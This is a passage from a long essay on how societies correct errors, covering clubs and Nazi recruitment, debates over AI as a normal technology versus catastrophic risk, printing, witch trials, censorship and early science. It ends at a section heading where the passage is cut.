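Both versions of the argument assume that a society with many independent groups is harder to dominate. Interwar Germany had many such groups. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) used surviving directories from the 1920s to count 22,127 associations in 229 towns and cities, excluding political and religious bodies. Choirs, sports clubs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' clubs made up more than 45 per cent. They also used a sample of party membership cards to measure how quickly people in each town joined the Nazi Party between 1925 and January 1933.

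People joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs per inhabitant. By January 1933, about 35 in every 1,000 people had joined in towns with above-median club density, compared with about 28 in other towns, a difference of 27 per cent. An increase in club density of one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, was associated with at least 15 per cent faster entry. The pattern held even for chess and hiking clubs. The likely reason is that club members trusted one another. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg who belonged to two gymnastics clubs, joined the party in 1929 and recruited many others through the clubs.

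Towns with more clubs may have differed in other ways that explain the result. Satyanath and colleagues adjusted for population, religion and the share of manual workers. They also found that membership of gymnastics and singing clubs in the 1860s, long before the Nazi Party existed, predicted later entry into the party. This makes it less likely that Nazi sympathies had produced the clubs. But when they compared only towns within the same German state, the effect fell by about half and was only marginally significant.

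The link also depended on the state government. Satyanath and colleagues rated each state's stability by how long the same government and party had held office and how often the main democratic parties had taken part in government. Outside Prussia, one standard deviation more clubs was associated with 0.44 standard deviations more party entry in the less stable states and essentially no difference in the stable ones. In Prussia, by far the largest state, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Prussia's government had banned political uniforms and many Nazi rallies, and had barred Hitler from speaking there for long periods.

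This finding counts against Madison's hope that a multitude of interests would keep a dangerous majority from forming. The clubs divided Germans by hobby, but a movement could recruit across all of them. It also counts against any version of market liberalism that relies on a lively society and distrusts a strong state. *The Narrow Corridor* fits the finding better, because it holds that society and the state must both be strong. But the study tests only part of the rival-power argument. Clubs such as choirs cannot call a general strike, and the count left out parties, which can organise resistance. Workers' clubs had a smaller effect on Nazi recruitment than other clubs, though the difference could be due to chance.

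### How the predictions differ

Popper and Harari would expect better courts, audits and newspapers to help a country correct more errors, while Madison and Acemoglu would expect them to work only against people whom someone else has the power to resist. The Brazilian audits fit both views because the mayors they were imposed on were weak.

The two views predict different outcomes when an abuse is well documented but its victims have no strong allies. If good institutions are enough, exposure should lead to a remedy. If rival power is decisive, evidence will accumulate, as it did for the weavers, without bringing a remedy until the balance of power changes. The views also differ about what happens when a check loses its backers. Prussia had good procedures, a working government and a police force willing to act against extremists, but these did not stop the more powerful national government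 from seizing control of the state in July 1932.

Under the institutional view, AI needs skilled inspectors with access to the systems being built by frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models. The question for the rival-power view is who could make a developer comply if it refused. A government might cut off the developer's electricity or chip supply, its engineers might stop work, or its largest customers might leave. Without such a threat, inspectors could find a serious fault and the company could ignore their report.

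Rivals can also make things worse. Two equally strong companies may stop each other from dominating a market while both cut safety testing to keep up. Rival power helps only if rivals have a reason to restrain dangerous conduct instead of copying it.

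## The case for gradual adaptation, and the case that correction comes too late

A government strong enough to overrule a frontier developer must still act before the damage becomes permanent. Some researchers expect AI to change society over decades, which would give ordinary regulators time to learn from mistakes. Others think people usually discover a technology's worst effects too late to undo them.

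The best-known case for gradual adaptation is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is like a new species that may escape human control. A technology can be normal in this sense and still have large effects, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

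### Why AI may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that forecasters often treat as one. Invention yields new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often along with new laws and ways of organising work. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only invention.

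Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Diffusion is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on a list of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most ran on simple, decades-old models. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting a diagnosis doctors had already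 made. This also counts against the theory, because hospitals were using the tool before anyone caught the flaw.

Self-driving cars fit the theory better. They took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely put an unproven car on every road. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the safer companies did better commercially. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their examples, which also include Tesla, cover only four companies, too few to prove much. Crashes are also easy to trace to a car, whereas researchers still argue over which harms social media has caused.

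### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm to come mainly from the use of AI, not its development, so they want to put most defences where people use it. If a criminal asks an AI model to write a persuasive email, the model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on what the criminal does with the email. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

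They call this approach resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, research on risks and support for a free press. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They think such limits would fail because the know-how is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think limits would concentrate power in a few companies, and that a flaw in one company's model would spread to every product built on it.

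Kapoor and Narayanan later defended this position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed a back door for its own use. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Tools that search software for flaws far faster than any person have also been freely available for years, and defenders have come to rely on them.

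The reply contains two concessions that weaken the case for patience. An attacker need not wait for organisations to reorganise, so slow diffusion gives no protection against deliberate misuse. In the early years of internet worms, before defences improved, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They also call governments' resilience efforts underwhelming. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling for "serious reforms" to the institutions that are supposed to provide stability (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

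### Technologies that societies held back

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, also predicts that ordinary institutions will cope, but it is much more optimistic about prevention. It responds to claims that a long ban on AI would require a worldwide police state or leave humanity to die of something else.

Its main example is nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. Regulators then tightened their requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. The United States did not complete any reactor begun after 1978 until 2023, and nuclear power has supplied only about a fifth of its electricity since the late 1980s. Other industries kept growing, and no police state followed. AI Impacts also lists climate engineering research,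 medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and genetic modification of humans, which one researcher in China carried out before his arrest. Most of the global pauses it found lasted about 50 years.

These cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them. Holding a technology back is also different from correcting an error. A country that stops building reactors may be avoiding accidents, or it may be giving up clean electricity for no good reason.

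Whether the precedent carries over to AI depends largely on hardware. AI Impacts points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, which gives regulators somewhere to intervene. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. AI Impacts itself says that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. It is too late to prevent the invention of models that people can already download.

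### The Collingridge dilemma

People can stop an invention early only if they know that it is dangerous. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

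One of his examples was the car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the deaths, fumes and traffic jams became obvious, people had already built suburbs and industries around driving.

Slow diffusion does not remove the dilemma. Factory owners spent decades rebuilding around electricity, which gave everyone time to learn about it, but each rebuilt factory was also harder to convert back. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide which emergency patients to treat first, and over ten years stops training nurses to do it. If doctors then discover that the system neglects some patients, the hospital would have to train nurses again before it could safely switch the system off.

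Still, the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. In the early decades of driving, few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety, yet governments later required seat belts and cleaner exhausts without getting rid of cars. Modifying an entrenched technology is often easier than removing it. Ignorance is also not always the main obstacle. The engineers who warned about Challenger's O-rings knew enough to justify stopping the launch, but their warning did not reach the person who could act on it.

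Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could monitor easily and change cheaply, and to keep alternatives available, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For the hospital, keeping an alternative available would mean paying for nurses to keep practising a skill it no longer needed every day. His advice is close to Popper's case for small reforms, but Collingridge saw that a reform that is easy to reverse today may become harder to reverse later. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suggest designing AI systems so that people can reverse the systems' actions.

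### Errors that leave nobody to correct them

Collingridge's advice helps only if the first serious mistake leaves people able to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that humanity cannot manage threats to its own survival by trial and error, because it would get no second try. Courts, safety rules and public attitudes developed largely through experience of disasters that left survivors. To prevent an unsurvivable error, institutions would have to act on warnings alone, which companies can dispute more easily than deaths.

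In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

In his best-known illustration, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, and no police force could watch every home. Real nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few groups other than states can make, but physicists had no way of knowing that bombs would be this hard to make until they did the research.

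A run of harmless inventions would not settle the question. If, for illustration, one invention in a thousand were a black ball, the chance of drawing a hundred balls safely would be about 90 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰), and the chance of drawing a thousand safely would be about 37 per cent. Bostrom did not claim to know the real frequency, and presented the vulnerable world as a hypothesis.

The remedies Bostrom considered are extreme. A world with such a technology might need surveillance good enough to stop any individual and a global authority able to bind any state. He acknowledged that such powers would bring their own dangers. A tyrant who captured them could disable every check, which might also be an irreversible error.

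Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system acting disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions) a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help whether or not the danger is real, and avoid restrictions that reasonable people can reject.

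That is a good argument against building a surveillance state now. However, an unknown probability could still be high, and no recovery plan can help if nobody survives the error. Some of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan support work before any harm occurs. For example, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA may stop an attacker from making a virus at all. Someone persuaded by Bostrom can support this too, but may also want to restrict the AI models that could help design the virus.

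### Whether past false alarms are reassuring

A common reply to such worries is that people have always feared new technology and have usually been wrong. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* makes a moderate version of this argument. It describes old fears that now seem amusing, and advises governments to address a technology's effects rather than "broad-based fears" about the technology itself.

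False alarms are a reason to ask for more evidence than a confident prediction of disaster. But people who list them tend to leave out the alarms that were right. Britain's handloom weavers had good reason to fear the power loom, even though later generations grew richer. American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants were dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor count them among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety. Other fears look foolish only because someone acted on them. If an inspector closes an unsafe mine before it collapses, nobody dies and the owner can say the inspector overreacted.

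The record also suffers from survivorship bias, because only societies that survived their technologies are left to write the history of them. If 1,000 worlds had all invented nuclear weapons 80 years ago, and each had run a 1 per cent risk every year of a war that kills everyone, about 450 would still have inhabitants (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). Historians on all 450 would find that no nuclear war had ever ended their civilisation, just as historians on perfectly safe worlds would, and some would conclude that the early fears were exaggerated.

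Survival may still be some evidence of safety, because more worlds survive when the risk is low, though philosophers disagree about how to count evidence when nobody could have observed the alternative. Even if survival counts in full, it is only about 2.2 times (1 ÷ 0.45) as likely under zero risk as under a 1 per cent annual risk. Someone who began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely would still give the 1 per cent risk a probability of nearly one in three.

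Survivorship bias matters less for smaller disasters, because neighbours and archaeologists can study a collapsed society, and investigators can study an accident or a near miss. The bias also barely weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical claim, that people adopted electricity and computers slowly. They openly assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for such patterns to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

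### What recent evidence shows about speed

Some of that evidence now exists. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

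The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given this a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached 94 per cent by September.

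Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. But the same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. This miss matters for the adaptation view because hacking with AI does not depend on slow organisations.

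Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer to most of these results. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote in September 2025 that they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so a new breakthrough should not count against their view. An AI system can pass a test without changing how firms work. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth.

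Fast adoption would count against the theory, and the evidence on it is mixed. Most forecasters Todd looked at expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue comes from customers paying to use the systems, so it reflects adoption as well as capability. Even so, AI assistance with 5.7 per cent of tasks leaves most work largely unchanged.

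The answer is therefore convincing about the wider economy so far, but less convincing about AI companies. A developer that uses AI to build better AI does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Narayanan told AI researchers in July 2026 that the pressure to adapt was reaching their field first. He said the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, causes a break with the past. In tests that Kapoor and colleagues reported in November, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research well enough for expert reviewers, who rejected the agents' papers.

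Slow organisations are also a mixed blessing because regulators can be slow too. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of failing to modernise it. A safety agency that takes fifteen years to hire experts, write rules and win the resulting lawsuits will be late even for a technology that takes ten years to spread.

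## Printing: whether a free flow of information corrects itself

Printing should be a good case for gradual adaptation, because presses with movable type spread across Europe from about 1450 and people had generations to learn what the technology could do. Printing also made copying cheap for the first time, so its history tests the hope that truth wins when people can publish freely. Harari thinks the European witch hunts refute that hope. Research on the hunts gives him some support, but it also suggests that royal judges did more to end them than writers or voters did.

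### Whether print fixed errors or multiplied them

A scribe who copied a star table by hand usually added a few mistakes, which the next scribe copied along with new ones. A reader who spotted a mistake could correct only their own copy. A printer produced hundreds of near-identical copies, so astronomers in different countries could check the same table against the sky and report errors to the publisher. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, traced the effects of printing on the Renaissance, the Reformation and modern science. A Working Library quotes her view that "typographical fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

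Her account fits the history of the atlas that Abraham Ortelius first published in Antwerp in 1570. Readers across Europe sent Ortelius corrections and new maps, and he used them in later editions. At least 28 editions had appeared by his death in 1598.

Adrian Johns attacked this account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). As Stallybrass summarises the case, printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts, printers often sold them in small runs to narrow groups, and readers used them in very different ways. Printers also corrected pages partway through a run and bound the old and new sheets together, so two copies of one edition could differ. Whiki's *Johns 1998* quotes his advice to look for times when people still disputed the principles that now seem essential to print. Johns found many such disputes in seventeenth-century London, where piracy was common. Readers learned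 to trust a book because they knew who had printed it and which guild rules or officials the printer had to obey.

In 1631 the king's printers in London left the word "not" out of the seventh commandment, and the press reproduced the error in about a thousand Bibles, which read "Thou shalt commit adultery". Any reader with another Bible could see the mistake, as Eisenstein would expect, but the king's officials had to call in the copies and fine the printers £300.

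According to Stallybrass, most scholars in the field think Johns discredited Eisenstein's thesis. But the two accounts can be combined, since Eisenstein explains how print made large-scale correction possible and Johns explains why it did not happen automatically. Ortelius had good reason to listen to his readers, because merchants and scholars wanted accurate maps and travellers could tell when a coastline was in the wrong place, but many books could not be checked this way.

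### A manual for witch-hunters

Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but they began hunting them on a large scale only in the age of print. Between 1450 and 1750 courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. In the fifteenth century some theologians developed a new theory that witches belonged to a conspiracy led by the devil, rather than being isolated village sorcerers. At first the theory circulated among a small number of clergy.

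Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, took it to a wider public in the *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook first printed in 1487. Kramer told judges how to investigate, interrogate and convict witches, and approved of torture, hearsay evidence and indefinite detention. Church authorities had obstructed his campaigns, so he added a papal bull and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne to make the book look respectable. Printers brought out thirteen more editions by 1520 and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620.

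A judge who followed Kramer's advice was unlikely to discover that it was wrong, because most people confessed under torture and each confession seemed to confirm the conspiracy.

Sociologists have tested the book's influence on 553 cities in Central Europe, using records of witch trials and printed editions from 1400 to 1650. About a quarter of the cities held at least one trial. A city's odds of holding its first trial in a given year were 29.7 per cent higher when about 2.8 editions of the *Malleus* had been printed in the previous ten years, one standard deviation above the average of 1.1. First trials were rare, so the absolute difference was small. A chance of 1 in 1,000, for example, would become about 1.3 in 1,000.

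Trials also spread by example. A city was more likely to start holding trials if nearby cities had recently held them, and if it had more trade links. The researchers think that magistrates who had read the theory often waited to see whether their neighbours would act on it. Trials could spread through personal contact too. In 1484, before the book existed, Kramer advised on an investigation in Ravensburg that ended with the execution of two women. A local chaplain who had worked with him then took a post in a nearby town and promoted a hunt that killed dozens.

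The researchers call the link with printing modest. They suspect the true effect was larger, because their data show where and when printers issued each edition but not how many copies they made or where those copies went. They also considered the reverse explanation, that persecution created a market for the book and so led printers to reissue it. But only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held any trials, and three of those five held none after 1489.

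That answer deals with demand in the printers' own cities, but not with a rise in fear across the whole region. A city's distance from the presses made no difference to its odds, and the count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the 29.7 per cent depends on timing alone. The model allows for religious battles and bad harvest weather, but something else that changed over the period could have increased both printing and trials. Print probably helped the hunts to spread, though nobody can say how many deaths it caused.

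Self-government did not reliably prevent witch trials. Free and imperial cities, which ran their own affairs or answered only to the emperor, had nearly six times the odds of a first trial. The researchers had thought these cities might be more cautious because they were more likely to have legal experts. Cities in the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance whose members were often run by merchants, had 82 per cent lower odds. This may be because merchants cared more about order and business, but Hanseatic cities also lay farther from the *Malleus* presses and the religious wars.

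Opponents of the trials could use the press too. The physician Johann Weyer argued in 1563 that many supposed witches were ill or deluded, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee anonymously published an attack on torture in 1631. Some of the worst German witch hunts took place between those dates. A magistrate under pressure from frightened neighbours could ignore Weyer's book.

### How the trials ended

Witchcraft was already hard to prove under the law, because French and imperial codes from the 1530s limited the use of torture and a pact with the devil leaves no physical evidence. Local judges avoided this difficulty by treating witchcraft as an exceptional crime to which the normal rules did not apply. *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) argues that trials declined as the French crown made those judges follow the rules.

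The Parlement of Paris, the highest court in France, reviewed death sentences from lower courts. It approved 74 of the 249 that reached it before 1600, and only 4.7 per cent of those it heard between 1611 and 1640. In January 1588 it banned trial by water, in which people threw a suspect into water to see whether she floated. Two months later its magistrates proposed that every witchcraft case should be open to appeal, but civil war and a siege of Paris intervened. In 1624 the magistrates were still stopping local officers from declaring witchcraft cases outside the court's jurisdiction.

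Johnson and Koyama's explanation works even if Parisian judges were as superstitious as local ones. In their model, a court can satisfy a frightened public by bending the rules of evidence, but trials are expensive and can lead to disorder. Each trial also frightens people in the next region. Demand for trials in region 1 is q + b × s₂, where q is the underlying level of fear, s₂ is how far the court in region 2 bends the rules, and b is how strongly fear spreads. A local court ignores the trouble it causes next door, but a central court has to deal with trouble in both regions. Suppose q is 1, b is 0.5, and courts dislike bending the rules as much as they dislike disappointing the public. Two local courts will then each bend the rules by 0.67, and a central court by only 0.40. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why a town will tolerate a factory whose smoke blows over another town.

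To test the idea, Johnson and Koyama compared 21 French regions over three periods between 1550 and 1699. Twelve regions held trials in the first period, seven in the second and three in the third. They measured the crown's power by tax revenue per head. After controlling for lasting differences between regions and for the growth of towns, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in tax revenue per head was associated with roughly half as many trials.

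The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of trials, because there are only 63 combinations of region and period, and five or six regions held most of the trials. Stronger government may also have brought other changes that calmed people. But individual cases support the explanation. In 1670 an apprentice weaver named Bacqué toured about 30 villages in the south-west with two counsellors from the regional high court. The villagers filed past him, and he identified 6,210 of them as witches. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, sent Bacqué to the Bastille and had the prosecutions annulled, on the ground that they would disturb most of the families in the province.

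The pattern also appears outside France. About three quarters of the people executed for witchcraft died in the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of mainly German states, or in Switzerland, where power was fragmented. The Empire had a supreme court but no effective system for sending cases to it. Scotland executed about three times as many people as England, partly because its government could not stop local judges from using torture illegally. In Spain, the highly centralised Inquisition told its investigators to look for natural causes first, and trials mostly stopped there after 1611.

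Appeals are a standard example of self-correction, so optimists can count this as a success, though an awkward one, because ordinary people often demanded the trials and the officials who stopped them answered to a king. Those officials also corrected the procedure without giving up the belief in witchcraft. As late as 1769, the English jurist William Blackstone deplored the abuses of the old trials while insisting that to deny witchcraft was to contradict the Bible. The correction was also slow. A century passed between the first edition of the *Malleus* and the Parlement's proposal of 1588, and appeals could not help people whom local judges had already burned.

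### The Catholic Index

The Church and its allies tried to control errors in print directly. The University of Paris issued the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544, and Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman one in 1559. The Roman list condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half of them contained nothing against religion, but their authors had left the Catholic faith.

*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) compares how often printers published listed and unlisted authors before and after each index appeared. Before 1544, a city within 500 kilometres of Paris had a 2.3 per cent chance of printing a given listed author in a given decade. That chance then fell by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to unlisted authors. Most other indexes also reduced forbidden printing. The Spanish index made almost no difference, probably because the Inquisition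 had already frightened printers there.

Compliance seems to have weakened with distance. The Paris index cut the probability by 2.3 percentage points in cities within 250 kilometres and by 1.3 points farther away, although most differences of this kind were small enough to be due to chance. Fear of punishment was probably not the only motive. Printers complied more in areas where many places were named after saints, which suggests that some agreed with the Church.

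The Church's censors missed a good deal. The New York Review of Books mentions that they overlooked *Moll Flanders* and *Fanny Hill* and did not list Copernicus until 1616, more than seventy years after his death. They were even slower to admit a mistake. Copernicus and Galileo stayed on the list until 1835, and the Church kept the Index until 1966, as *A Brief History* recounts.

Censorship may also have driven talented people away. Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022), in *The unintended consequences of censorship*, used a biographical dictionary of notable Germans and treated each person's place of death as their last place of work. Cities that printed more forbidden books attracted more of these people. In 129 of the larger cities, an extra 100 forbidden editions in a decade was associated with about 0.2 more notable arrivals, compared with an average of 0.34 arrivals. The pattern appeared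 in Catholic cities but not in Protestant ones, where printing a forbidden author took less courage.

The finding does not prove that thinkers were fleeing the censors. A lively city might attract both scholars and adventurous printers. The count of forbidden books also starts in 1450, so it includes works printed before their authors were banned.

*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) gives a larger estimate of the damage. It counts the works of scholars at Italian universities and academies, including later editions. The median published scholar had 93 publications in the generations active between 1470 and 1539, but only 27 in those active between 1680 and 1749. Across Europe as a whole, the median fell only from 53 to 51.

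Blasutto and de la Croix then built a model in which each generation learns from the books the last one left behind, and printers choose between safe and unorthodox work. They estimate that the Church censored about 18 per cent of unorthodox books. This was enough to cut the share of unorthodox authors from 52 to 29 per cent, because each lost book left fewer ideas for the next generation. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher. The logarithm keeps a few very prolific authors from dominating the average, so the result does not mean 43 per cent more books. About half of the loss came from talented people moving into safe subjects. Censorship meant to remove errors can therefore also remove people who would have found the censor's own errors. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how ideas pass between generations,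 but the raw figures also clearly show the fall in output.

### Rival rulers and rival printers

The Index failed to stop Protestantism largely because no single ruler controlled Europe's presses. France and most of Germany did not accept the Roman lists. When the theologians of Paris tightened their rules, the book trade moved to Lyon and other provincial towns, and printers in Holland took some of the business. Germany's political fragmentation protected dissident printers, but it also left accused witches without an effective appeal. In Spain, by contrast, the Inquisition restrained witch trials and enforced the ban on books.

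Printing gave religious dissenters a better chance. Becker and colleagues cite a 2014 study by the economist Jared Rubin, who found that cities with a working press by 1500 turned Protestant significantly more often than cities without one. The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold studied competition by following individual printing firms and using the deaths of printers, which changed the number of competitors in a city for reasons unrelated to religion. They found that Protestant ideas spread further where several printers competed, and that those cities were more likely to write the Reformation into law. A lone printer could not risk offending the town council, but a printer with rivals could lose customers by refusing to print what they wanted to read.

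Luther's pamphlets and the *Malleus* both sold well, so competition did not favour truth as such, but it did help to correct at least one abuse. Luther began his protest in 1517 by attacking the sale of indulgences, which promised buyers less punishment for their sins. The Church condemned him, lost much of northern Europe, and then banned the trade in the 1560s. The ban took about fifty years and came only after the critics had won the backing of princes and cities, as the rival-power account would predict. Europeans went on fighting over religion for most of the next century.

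### The Ottoman delay

The Ottoman Empire is an example of a society in which most people did without the press. Historians now doubt the familiar story that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, because neither decree survives and the story comes mainly from European travellers. Jews were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenians and Greeks later set up presses of their own. But no Muslim ran an official press for books in Arabic script until 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert, to open one. The permission did not cover religious works.

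One explanation is that the sultans relied on religious scholars to make their rule seem legitimate, and those scholars would have lost influence if ordinary people could buy books. Printing also threatened the scribes' livelihoods. Low demand may have mattered as much as either, since few people could read and those who could often preferred manuscripts. Müteferrika printed only seventeen titles before his death, and some copies remained unsold.

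Europe printed on a far larger scale. The catalogue that Becker and colleagues used lists about 710,000 editions from European presses by 1650. An Ottoman geographer who found a mistake in a map could correct the manuscript, but had no easy way to reach everyone who owned a copy. The harm this did to the empire is much harder to estimate, because the conditions that kept presses out may also have held back learning in other ways.

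### How England gave up licensing

England had relied on prior censorship, under which an official called a licenser had to approve a text before anyone could print it. In 1557 the crown gave the Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search for illegal presses. The guild had a commercial reason to find them. The system broke down at the start of the civil war, and Parliament restored it in 1643. John Milton replied with *Areopagitica* (1644), which argued that truth would never lose to falsehood in an open contest. But Milton would not have extended the freedom to print to Catholic books, and he later worked as a licenser himself.

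A new act in 1662 limited the number of master printers in London to twenty and confined printing to London, York, Oxford and Cambridge. It lapsed for six years in 1679, which gave Milton's theory an early test. Titus Oates had recently made up a story about a Catholic plot to murder Charles II. Pamphleteers spread the story, and juries believed it. The courts sent more than a dozen innocent men to their deaths. They convicted Oates of perjury only in 1685, after a Catholic king had come to the throne, and that change of ruler did much to correct the lie.

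Parliament revived licensing that year but let it lapse for good in 1695, largely for practical reasons. The House of Commons complained about the Stationers' monopoly, the officials' fees, the searches of private houses and the delays to imported books. The philosopher John Locke had lobbied against the act on similar grounds, and also argued that people should be free to print what they were free to say, provided they answered for it afterwards. Members of Parliament tried to write a replacement, but the parties distrusted each other too much to agree on who should control it.

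An elected chamber made this correction, and it bound the government. Newspapers soon appeared in provincial towns, and London had a daily paper by 1702, though Parliament taxed newspapers from 1712. Ministers could no longer stop an accusation from appearing in print, but they could still have its author jailed for seditious libel, even if the accusation was true. Until 1792 most judges told juries to decide little more than whether the defendant had published the words.

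## Science: whether the model case corrects its own errors

English printers still needed a licence when Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society, launched *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665. A group of natural philosophers had founded the society in London in 1660, and its royal charter let its council license its publications. The council told some of its members to read the journal before it went to press, so other investigators, rather than bishops or guild officials, judged a scientific text. Harari and other defenders of self-correction treat science as a leading example, and researchers have now measured how well science corrects itself.

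### How science is supposed to correct itself

Scientists publish their results and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Critics look for flaws, and some try the experiment themselves. In 1672 Isaac Newton reported in the Royal Society's journal that a prism spreads white light into colours because white light is a mixture of them. Robert Hooke disputed the explanation, and Francis Line, an English Jesuit in Liège, disputed the result itself. The argument continued in print until April 1676, when the society had the experiment performed at a meeting and confirmed Newton's result.

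Critics need a reason to spend their time looking for errors. Scientists give credit to whoever reports a discovery first, and the credit can be greatest for overturning what most experts believe. In the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren blamed a bacterium. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. Trials later showed that antibiotics cured most ulcers, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Someone who repeats an ordinary study and finds nothing can expect much less credit.

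Science is also weak at enforcement. An editor can retract a paper, which means telling readers not to rely on it, but nobody can make scientists stop believing it.

### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

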